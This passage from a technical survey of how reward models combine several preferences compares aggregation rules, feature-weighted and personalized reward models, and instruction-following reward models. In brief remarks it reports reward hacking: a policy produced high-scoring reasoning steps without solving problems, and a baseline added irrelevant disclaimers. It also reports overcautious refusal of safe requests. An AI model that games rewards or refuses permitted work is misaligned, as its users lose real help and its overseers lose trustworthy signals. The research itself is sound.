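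Gao and colleagues also report an increase from 24.4% to 39.5% on "out-of-domain" property combinations. However, their reinforcement learning data included 10,000 molecules for each of the ten tasks, so these combinations were not held out during that stage of training.

When reward scores are multiplied together, a single score of zero makes the whole reward zero, whatever the other scores are. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a recommendation system, replaces very low scores with a small positive number before taking a weighted geometric mean. It also says that the geometric mean does not guarantee improvement on every objective.

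With the minimum, a high score on one preference cannot make up for a low score on another. The minimum ranks a response with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 above one with 0.3 and 0.9, while the product ranks the second response higher (0.27 to 0.25). Adding more scores also never raises the minimum. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found this useful when rewarding the steps of a mathematical solution. Training on the sum of step rewards collapsed early because the model learned to produce high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, while training on the minimum was stable. The scores were for successive steps on one criterion, so the result is only indirect evidence about combining different preferences.

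Taking the minimum is considered cautious partly because of its use in ensembles, which are several reward models trained to measure the same thing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the lowest score protects against overestimation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response. This protection disappears when each model measures a different preference. If the only model trained to identify medical advice fails to detect the melatonin sentence, a brevity model's score cannot correct the error.

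### Utilities with a threshold

Maura-Rivero and colleagues borrow from the Inada conditions in economics, which describe a good that is extremely valuable to someone who has almost none of it and nearly worthless to someone who has plenty. Their rule transforms a reward r with a threshold τ, a penalty factor b and a curvature γ:

- at or below the threshold, the new score is b(r − τ);
- above it, the new score is (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where c = r − τ + 1, or ln(c) when γ is 1.

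The best settings in the search were τ = 0, b = 2 and γ = 1. With these settings, a harmlessness score of 3 becomes 1.4, and a score of −3 becomes −6.

They trained Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data and compared the rule with an equal-weight sum, using a larger Gemma model to judge the replies. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the rule won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, but 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

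They transformed only the harmlessness score, so enough helpfulness could still make up for any amount of harm, though it took twice as much helpfulness as before. The extra penalty was crucial. When they set b to 1, the model began to avoid answering, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. When they removed the curvature instead, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, so flattening high scores contributed little to the gains.

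Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings. They also did not compare it with a sum that gave harmlessness more weight. The baseline was also badly broken, adding a disclaimer that it was not a doctor when asked about food and culture. Some of the gain may therefore come from less reward hacking rather than a better combination of the two preferences. The fixed threshold may be another weakness, since a fixed reference of zero hurt results in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

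### When the choice of rule matters

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, compared seven rules for combining separately trained reward models, including a weighted sum, a minimum, a median and a product. Each reward model covered one of about a dozen principles, such as factuality and conciseness. The policies trained with these rules all beat one trained on a single reward model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. The comparison used GPT-2-medium, a very small model, and a GPT-4 judge that chose the better response overall. Some of the principles were also strongly correlated, and the rules can only differ on responses where the principles disagree.

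*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) explains when training on a combined score lowers one of the rewards in it. After a small training step, the average of an individual reward rises if that reward's covariance with the combined score is positive, and falls if it is negative. Suppose correctness has variance 1 across a policy's responses, brevity has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The covariance of correctness with the equal-weight sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training makes answers shorter and less correct even though the total reward rises.

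Lu and Jiang then trained models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems, using nine existing methods that included a weighted sum and a softened worst-case rule. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight methods improved conciseness and clarity but let accuracy fall, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum had this problem. Their own method raises a preference's weight when its covariance gets too low. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy still fell from its peak under this method, but by 10.1 percentage points instead of 14.9.

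The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a rule. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has two responses, and one satisfies neither of two preferences. If the other satisfies one preference, the total rewards are 0 and 1, and if it satisfies both, they are 0 and 2. *GDPO* (2026) points out that GRPO turns both pairs into the same training signal, so it reinforces satisfying both preferences no more than satisfying one. The paper's method, also called GDPO, preserves the difference by standardizing each reward separately before adding them.

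Gao and colleagues got their 9.5% result using GDPO with a plain average, so standardizing rewards separately does not prevent compensation. Evidence that it improves results on new prompts is also mixed. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), GDPO reached 44.6% accuracy with three rewards, compared with 39.7% for GRPO, but both reached about 52% with four rewards.

### OR, NOT and badly calibrated scores

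People sometimes want a response to have either of two qualities, or to lack one. In the table, p is the probability that a response is good on A, and q is the probability that it is good on B.

| Rule | A or B | Not A | Effect of one wrong score | Wrong choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No direct form | Negative weight | Full error, times the weight | A preference is a requirement |
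| Log-sigmoid sum | log(p + q − pq), if independent | log(1 − p) | Overestimates have a limited effect, underestimates can have a large one | Preferences overlap, or quality beyond "good" matters |
| Minimum | Maximum of p and q | 1 − p | A score that is too low can decide the result | One preference is out of reach |
| Inada-inspired | No direct form | Reverse the score and set a new threshold | Overestimates shrink, underestimates grow | No threshold has a stable meaning |

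A weighted sum cannot express OR because it keeps rewarding the second alternative after the response has satisfied the first. Its version of NOT is a negative weight, which also keeps rewarding less of a property without limit. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) uses negative weights to optimize for the opposite of a reward, but doing this with a reward for length could produce an empty answer. Weights learned from data can also turn negative unintentionally. Williams fitted weights to human choices, and the reward model for sycophancy was the only one to get a negative weight, because people had preferred the more sycophantic responses.

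Probabilities handle NOT more naturally, but the reference point has to suit the purpose. If "helpful" means beating the 85th percentile of ordinary responses, most ordinary responses count as "not helpful". The formulas also mishandle contradictions. "Brief and not brief" should have a probability of 0, but if the probability of "brief" is 0.5, the product gives 0.25 and the minimum gives 0.5. Formal task languages (covered in a later section) also use minimum and maximum for AND and OR.

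Suppose a reward model overestimates one response's score by 3 points and β is 1. A raw sum makes that response 20 times too likely relative to the others. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.1 if the true probability of being good was 0.9, and 2.1 if it was 0.45. An underestimate of 3 points has a larger effect with the log-sigmoid, reducing a probability of 0.9 to 0.31. If the scores were combined by taking their minimum, that underestimate would probably determine the response's combined score by itself.

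The minimum also fails when no useful answer can satisfy one of the preferences. Suppose a user asks the library's assistant which painkiller to take, and every useful answer scores 0.1 on avoiding medical advice. If these answers score higher on every other preference, the minimum is 0.1 for all of them. A sourced, accurate answer then scores no higher than a rambling one, while a product would still give the sourced answer a higher score.

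## Reward models built from shared features and adjustable weights

A developer who combines separately trained reward models has to guess the weights, because the scores have no common unit. Another approach is to score several features of each response and estimate the weights from people's overall choices. In its simplest form, the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d φ_d(x, y)

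where each φ is a feature of response y to prompt x, such as its brevity, and each w is that feature's weight. Doubling a feature's scale halves its fitted weight, so the units no longer matter. But the formula is still a weighted sum, so it requires preferential independence and allows compensation.

### Named features with fitted weights

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used features that people can read and check. They prompted a language model to score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, and added the response's length as a fourteenth. They then standardized the features to mean 0 and variance 1 and fitted the weights with logistic regression, which gives a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the features.

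They did this once with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and once with Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. The table gives the weights they fitted on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic comparison data from the previous section.

| Feature | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readable, not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
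| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Unbiased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers the user's individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, a response that is one standard deviation better on helpfulness, detail and factual accuracy, and equal on everything else, has a 66% chance of being chosen. But the weights are not reliable measures of single preferences. A one standard deviation increase in readability raises the chance of being chosen to 55% with one scorer and lowers it to 47% with the other, even though the human choices are the same. Features such as "readable" and "easy to understand" overlap, so the regression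 can split the weight between them in different ways. This does little harm when the two features vary together, but it could produce wrong scores for responses that have only one of them.

Go and colleagues compared these models with an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5-XL. They trained two copies of each type on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 responses. The two copies of the feature-based model continued to give the selected responses similar scores, while the scores from the two ordinary models diverged.

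To study over-optimization, the researchers treated a reward model trained on more data as the true standard and trained the other models on its choices. They then checked whether the true score kept rising with the learned score as the number of candidates grew. For the Flan-T5 feature model, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93 on both HH-RLHF and SHP, a dataset of replies to online posts. For the ordinary model, it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP. The GPT-3.5 version reached 0.98 or higher, but they tested it only up to 16 candidates, which leaves less room for over-optimization.

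They also asked Claude 2 to compare the response each reward model rated best out of 16 with a randomly chosen one. On HH-RLHF, the selected response won 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 features, 74% with Flan-T5 features and 59% with the ordinary model. On SHP, the figures were 67%, 58% and 56%, and the difference between Flan-T5 features and the ordinary model was within the margin of error.

All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the advantage may differ for current ones. The tests also covered new responses rather than new combinations of preferences. The regression learned its weights from overall choices, in which people had already combined the features.

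### One network with several attribute scores

Scoring 13 features with separate prompts is slow. A multi-attribute reward model instead uses a single network with several small output layers, called heads, that each predict one attribute. Developers usually train the heads on numerical ratings, which are harder to collect than simple comparisons.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with an overall head and attribute heads. Their loss is the sum of the overall head's Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons and the attribute heads' squared error on ratings. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts because both losses adjust the same internal representation.

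Tests of the method used Gemma-2B and prompts from a different dataset than the training data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. Averaging two separately trained models, one for overall preference and one for attributes, gave worse best-of-n results than the overall model alone, because the attribute model was weak. Joint training beat every alternative in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. It worked about as well with only the overall head, so the benefit came mainly from a better shared representation, not from combining the scores. With the same attribute ratings, a jointly trained 7-billion-parameter model also outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

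Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average attribute score is at least c times the overall score minus a constant ε. This is a weak guarantee for combined preferences because it doesn't ensure that responses are ranked correctly. For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 1, overall scores of 4 and 2 guarantee average attribute scores of at least 1 and 0, but the actual averages could be 1.5 and 3, which reverses the order. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a response could still fail badly on one attribute.

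The attribute heads still need weights if a developer wants to use their scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, propose a method called ENCORE that sets the weights without any further training. It measures the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is low when most ratings are the same and high when they are spread evenly. The weight of rule k is

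w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−H_j/τ)

with τ set to 2 by default. A rule with an entropy of 1 therefore gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

Li and colleagues based ENCORE on a pattern they found after having Llama3-70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people. The higher a rule's entropy, the less often its ratings agreed with human choices, with a correlation of −0.93. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, ENCORE was 88.5% accurate, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 86.0% for a small network trained to set the weights, and 82.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same starting point. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

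Entropy does not measure how important a rule is. If 2% of the training responses violate a privacy rule and a judge rates each response 0 or 1, the rule's entropy is 0.10. If half of them violate it, the entropy is 0.69, and the rule gets about 26% less weight relative to the others, even though privacy matters just as much. Li and colleagues also prove that training gives almost no weight to a rule that fails to rate better responses higher. That proof doesn't justify giving high-entropy rules less weight, because a rule can have high entropy and still rank every pair correctly. The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the observed correlation, which might not hold for preferences other than safety.

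### Whether reward models represent attributes separately

A separate weight for safety is useful only if the model distinguishes safety from other kinds of quality. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models capture different dimensions of preference. It uses probing, in which researchers train a classifier on a model's internal representations to see what information they contain. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses cannot show whether a model represents these dimensions separately, because a model can pick correctly without doing so.

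A successful probe for safety shows that the reward model contains information about safety, but the model may not use it in its score. Probes for safety and helpfulness could also both succeed by detecting the same general signal of answer quality. To test whether a model can combine the two, researchers would also need responses that are safe but unhelpful, and helpful but unsafe.

Some evidence suggests that the dimensions overlap. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had Claude write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, then measured the average difference between their representations in an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. By one measure, eleven concepts amounted to about 3.5 independent directions.

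Some of this overlap may come from the text rather than the reward model, because Claude's safer responses may also have expressed better values. When Eldagla and colleagues had two models write the examples, the two sets gave similar directions for most of the six concepts they compared, but partly opposite ones for "repetition".

### Features learned from many users

Named features require someone to list what matters in advance. Three groups independently proposed learning the features from many people's choices instead: Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. Their methods are called reward-feature models, PReF and LoRe. In all three, the reward for user h is

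r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

The features φ are the same for everyone, and w_h is a short list of weights for one user. The developer trains the features and weights together on comparisons labeled with the person who made them. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, so it needs few comparisons.

The methods differ mainly in how they fit the weights. LoRe requires them to be nonnegative and add up to one, while the other two allow negative weights. PReF also shows a new user the pairs of responses whose comparison would most reduce its uncertainty. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

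| Method | Unseen users in the test | Comparisons per new user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model (Barreto and colleagues) | 500 synthetic users with 13 likes or dislikes | 10 | About 70% accuracy |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Synthetic users with two traits each | 5, 10 and 20 | 77%, 83% and 85% |
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | 1,000 synthetic users, each a mix of ten reward models | 9 | 93–96% accuracy |
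| LoRe | 20 people who compared summaries | 50 | 66–67% accuracy |
| LoRe | 643 people in the PRISM dataset | About 4 | 71% accuracy (affected by a bug) |
| Reward basis decomposition (Eldagla and colleagues) | 60 people in the Community Alignment dataset | 5 to 50 | 65–66% accuracy |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the users and tasks differ. The PReF paper also calls its figures win rates in one place and AUC in another. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

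Barreto and colleagues defined their users by 13 features that a program can compute, such as a response's length and its number of adverbs. Each user either liked or disliked each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model was not given these features and had to learn its own. With the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, predicted new users' choices no better than chance. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help either, which suggests that training on everyone's choices without distinguishing between people loses some information about how they differ. Ten comparisons may also be too few to refit a whole layer.

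The LoRe results on synthetic users provide less evidence about mixtures. In the most varied group, each user followed one of the ten reward models almost exclusively. Even in the most mixed group, a typical user's weights were about as concentrated as a 66–34 split between two reward models.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. They used 15 comparisons to fit each person's weights. In the next 15, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's usual answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The study did not include answers tailored to a different volunteer, so some of the gain could come from changes that almost everyone liked.

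### Personal weights on real preference data

Eldagla and colleagues measured how much personal weights add to a prediction based on what everyone likes. Their method, reward basis decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the personal adjustment. Setting δ_u to zero gives a reward model for the whole population, so any loss of accuracy measures how much δ_u contributed.

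They found no such loss. On Community Alignment, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. This test used 200 English-speaking users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared weights predicted about 67% of choices correctly, compared with 64% for the original reward model. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another, randomly chosen person.

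Personal adjustments did not help new users either. For 60 people whose data was not used in training, the shared weights alone were 66.6% accurate. Adding a personal adjustment fitted to 5 comparisons lowered accuracy to 65.4%. With 50 comparisons it was 66.1%, still slightly below the shared weights alone.

This could mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences, so the researchers also tested it on synthetic users with known preferences. Predictions for these users were 91% accurate with each user's own weights and 52% accurate with a single set of weights for everyone. The researchers also inserted artificial preferences into the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences with that amount of data, but it may miss weak ones or ones that the reward model represents differently. It matched only about half of the synthetic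 users to the right set of preferences, so it can predict someone's choices without identifying the preferences behind them.

These results conflict with LoRe's 71% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 61% for a single reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in LoRe's released code, which formatted the rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and the chosen ones as plain text. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. When they corrected this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They report that the LoRe team attributed the higher published figures to this error.

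The synthetic users also show why negative weights matter. With one feature, LoRe's nonnegative weights cannot represent both a user who likes brevity and one who dislikes it. Its accuracy was 51%, and allowing negative weights raised this to 89%. LoRe reached the same accuracy with nonnegative weights and two features, since one can represent brevity and the other length.

### How varied the training users must be

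A model cannot learn to separate two features if every training user cares about them in the same proportion. Suppose one user gives brevity and citations a weight of 1 each, and another gives them a weight of 2 each. Both users' choices depend only on the sum of the two features, so the model could learn a single feature for "brief and well sourced". It then couldn't represent a new user who cares only about brevity. Adding one such user to the training data would solve the problem.

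Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem about regret, the total reward lost by not giving users their best response. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of shared features, that the set of users is finite, and that each user's best response beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. The users are diverse enough if their weights reveal every feature error that would change someone's best response. If they are, a simple algorithm that always acts on its current estimates has bounded regret, however long it runs. Otherwise, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

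It is sufficient for the users' weight vectors to span the whole feature space. For twenty features, this takes at least twenty users with linearly independent weights, but not a user for each pair of features. Twenty users who each care about a different feature would be enough. If rewards are weighted sums of the features, a developer could learn the features from people with single preferences. However, the theorem does not show that real rewards have this form, and it covers a fixed group of users rather than new ones.

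Kang also says that diversity determines how much data a developer needs when learning from a fixed dataset. However, the theorem for that case does not assume diversity, so it is unclear how much diversity matters there.

In Barreto and colleagues' analysis, collecting more comparisons from the same people cannot remove all of the error, because those people may not represent everyone else. For a fixed number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled person. PReF, by contrast, needs data in which several people judge the same pair of responses. PRISM has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add synthetic judgments to it.

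### New mixtures, missing features and interactions

The experiments with synthetic users test a limited form of generalization to new combinations. The PReF experiment used seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as preferring concise or verbose answers. Each of the 84 users had a different pair of traits, so the test users had pairs that were absent from training. A language model played each user and could combine the two traits in its own way, so the good results are some evidence that a weighted sum can approximate new pairs. In the experiment with 13 likes and dislikes, by contrast, a weighted sum generated the users' choices.

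Both experiments gave the model comparisons from each new user, and those comparisons already reflected that user's combination of preferences. A stricter test would fit one set of weights to a user who only wants brevity and another to a user who only wants formality, then add the two sets to predict the choices of someone who wants both, without any data from that person.

A new set of weights also cannot make up for a missing feature. Suppose a new user cares only about humor, but none of the training users did. If the funnier answers in the user's comparisons tend to be informal, the model will give informality a high weight. It may then prefer an informal answer without a joke to a formal one with a good joke.

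Barreto and colleagues ran a test in which the shared features could lack some that a new user needed. They used eight or ten existing reward models as simulated users, trained their model on all but one, and adapted it to the one left out with 50 comparisons. In most cases, it predicted that user's choices at least as well as an ordinary reward model did. But the simulated users tended to agree with each other, so the one left out may not have needed many new features.

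Interactions cause a different kind of failure. Suppose half of the questions are technical, and a user wants brief answers to those and long answers to the rest. The right length is always worth 2 points.

| Question | True value of brief minus long | Model with "brief" | Model with "brief" and "brief and technical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | +2 | 0 | −2 + 4 = +2 |
| Not technical | −2 | 0 | −2 |

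If brevity is the model's only feature, its best weight is 0, as if the user did not care about length. If 80% of the questions were technical, the best weight would be about 1, and the model would choose the brief answer every time, even when the user wants a long one. To fix this, the model needs a feature for the combination of a brief response and a technical question. More comparisons would not help, and neither would a feature for "the question is technical", because it adds the same amount to both responses' scores.

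Learned features can represent such a combination because they depend on both the prompt and the response. The model has to learn the feature before the new user arrives, though, which requires training data from users whose choices depended on it. Another option is a network that sets different weights for different prompts, which could give brevity a positive weight for technical questions and a negative one for the rest. But weights that depend only on the prompt cannot represent an interaction between two properties of the response, such as the earlier one between summaries and two-sentence answers.

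## Reward models that read preferences as written instructions

A reward model with fixed features can miss a preference for brief answers to technical questions and long answers to other questions, but a person can write that preference in one sentence. So some reward models read the preference as text, along with the prompt and the response. A developer who wants a new combination of preferences can then write a new sentence instead of retraining the model. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to images, video and audio.

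The method depends on the model applying the whole instruction, and on the instruction containing the rule for combining the preferences. For example, "Be brief and cite sources" doesn't specify how much extra length a source justifies, so the model has to supply that tradeoff itself.

### Models that ignore the instruction

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) added strange instructions to existing sets of comparisons. One was to rate responses at random, so a model that followed it would agree with the original labels half the time. Another was to pick out bad examples by giving poorer responses higher ratings, so a model that followed it would mostly disagree with the labels.

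Several models barely changed their choices when the instructions changed. On Preference Bench, a set of comparisons written by GPT-4, Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with 88.3% of the labels with no added instruction and 86.5% when the instruction asked for bad examples. Prometheus-2, a judge model trained to apply written criteria, still agreed with 87.6% when told to rate at random. GPT-4 Turbo followed instructions much better, and its agreement fell to 30.9% when it was asked for bad examples. Completely reversing its usual choices would have given about 15%.

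Ordinary tests can miss this problem. Preference Bench includes a criterion with every comparison, but most models did nearly as well without it, because the better response was usually better by any standard. Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which response is better. For an essay prompt on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional facts and history, and the other is coverage of the economic impact on the food industry. A model that doesn't use the criterion can get only half of these comparisons right.

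Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on two versions of a dataset written by GPT-4 Turbo, plus some general preference data, then tested it on new prompts. The context is a criterion in one version and a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, in the other. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small sample of the dataset.

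| Model | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| Mistral reward model, after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

The user profiles are the closest this study came to testing combinations. They describe five invented people, and each profile is used to judge comparisons on many subjects. The fine-tuned model was trained on criteria and scenarios, not on these profiles, and its accuracy ranged from 67% to 92% depending on the profile. However, the labels were the choices GPT-4 Turbo made when it read the profile. When GPT-4 Turbo scored each response separately, it matched only 73.8% of those labels, so some of the fine-tuned model's errors probably come from unreliable labels.

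The criteria rarely require a model to combine anything. The pizza criterion requires both nutrition and history, but the competing essay has neither, so a model that checks for only one of them still chooses correctly. The same data could support a harder test, in which the instruction includes both criteria and says that nutrition comes first and economics second. The fine-tuned model judges single criteria almost perfectly, so most of its mistakes on the joint instruction would be composition errors. Pitis and colleagues did not run this test.

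They did show how to separate misreading a user from misjudging a response. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses, and let Δ̂ be the reward model's estimate. If c is the user's actual context and ĉ is the context the model assumes, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the correct context, and the second is the change in its estimate when it uses the wrong one. Suppose a doctor values a technical answer 2 points more than a simple one. The model estimates the difference at 1.5 when scoring for a doctor and at −1 when scoring for a layperson. If it scores for a layperson, its error is 3 points, with 0.5 from scoring the responses inaccurately and 2.5 from scoring them for the wrong kind of user. A written instruction can remove the second part, but only for the preferences it states.

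The text can also come from a user's past choices. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile from 32 of a user's comparisons, the fine-tuned model predicted the user's other choices with 76.2% accuracy on average, compared with 52.8% without a profile.

### Training on written principles

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to follow what they call principles, such as a preference for clear, concise language without jargon. They assembled 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training, and kept the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

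Yu and colleagues created the benchmark by having ten language models answer each prompt while trying to follow a given principle. Four judge models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm extracted the longest ranking that enough of the judges supported. Two people checked each result, and the researchers kept the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, which contain 31,806 pairs of responses. The training data, about 4,000 rankings on different prompts, came from the same process without the human check.

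The model, RewardAnything-8B, is based on Qwen3-8B. It takes the principle, the prompt and all the responses together, writes out its reasoning, and then scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, and rewarded it mainly for matching the judges' verdicts. Larger mistakes reduce the reward more. For example, if the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses reduces it more than swapping the last two.

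| Model | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (scalar) | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything-8B, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 63.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-4.1, which had helped to produce the correct answers. But the version that never saw a principle ranked 67.4% of the pairs correctly, so many of the pairs can be ranked on general quality alone. Seeing the principles added 14.5 points. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the correct verdicts instead of using reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 62.3%, lower than before training.

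The paper defines the task to include principles that combine criteria and rank them by priority, but it is unclear how much of RABench uses such principles. The paper does not list the 50 test principles, and it reports scores by subject and category but not by the number of criteria. Some of its sample principles name several qualities, such as the one about clear, concise, jargon-free language, but none ranks one quality above another.

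In a separate test, Yu and colleagues varied the priorities in the principle. They used the hard comparisons in the RM-Bench benchmark, which pair a correct, concise response with an incorrect, detailed one. The model chose the correct response 82.5% of the time when the principle mentioned only accuracy, and 81.6% when it put accuracy first and used length to break ties. It did so notably less often when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance. Yu and colleagues conclude that people who write a principle with several goals should specify which comes first.

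That advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence that the model can apply a priority rule. The tie-breaker never mattered because one response in each pair was wrong, so a model that used only the first half of the principle would have done just as well. Testing the second half would require two correct responses of different lengths. The equal-importance result is also hard to interpret, since each response satisfied one criterion and failed the other. Choosing the detailed response counted as an error even though the principle didn't rule it out.

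The wording experiment has a similar limitation. A principle that listed only accuracy and detail as criteria sometimes did worse than a vague one about good responses, and adding structured rules gave the largest improvement. But one of those rules was that a correct, concise response is always better than an incorrect, detailed one, which is the answer to every hard comparison.

A final experiment used RewardAnything as the only source of reward for training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 safety prompts. The principle, which was not among the original 200, ranked goals that could conflict. The resulting policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests and more often offered an alternative when refusing an unsafe one. The experiment did not include a second policy trained with the goals in a different order, so it does not show whether the ranking itself had any effect.

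### Who sets the weights

Written instructions for combining preferences can contradict each other without anyone noticing. The documentation for Yu and colleagues' software includes a sample principle that assigns 40% to accuracy, 30% to clarity, 20% to practical value and 10% to safety, but also puts safety first if the criteria conflict. Suppose one response scores 3 on safety and 9 on everything else, and another scores 10 on safety and 6 on everything else. The weights favor the first response, 8.4 to 6.4, but the priority rule favors the second. To write a formula, the developer would have had to choose between the two rules, but a language model will return a score even if the developer hasn't chosen.

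If the text only names the criteria, the weights depend on the judge model. To study how much they vary, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. After excluding two judges that favored responses based on their order, they found that judges that disagreed about the overall winner still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The judges' overall choices implied different weights, even when Cao and colleagues estimated every judge's weights from the same attribute judgments.

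This suggests that judge models often differ in how they combine preferences rather than in how they assess each one. But this is only part of the explanation, because they agreed much less on some of the most influential attributes. For example, judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

Cao and colleagues then tried to make four judges match a given set of preference labels. For each judge and dataset, they picked six important attributes. They either listed these in the prompt as a rubric or used the judge's separate verdict on each and fitted the weights to labeled examples. Fitted weights were more accurate than the rubric for three judges and 0.07 percentage points less accurate for the fourth. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric made the judge more accurate but moved its implied weights further from the target weights. A judge can therefore agree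 with more labels without combining the criteria as intended. The rubric did not state any weights, so the experiment does not show whether judges would follow stated weights.

### RMGAP and combinations of style

In the studies so far, the instruction tells the model what to look for. *RMGAP* tests whether reward models can work out a combination of style preferences from a user's situation. It defines a style profile by five traits, each with five levels:

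- formality, from casual to highly formal
- conciseness, from terse to verbose
- technicality, from everyday language to highly specialized
- objectivity, from highly subjective to strictly objective
- structure, from fragmented to rigorous

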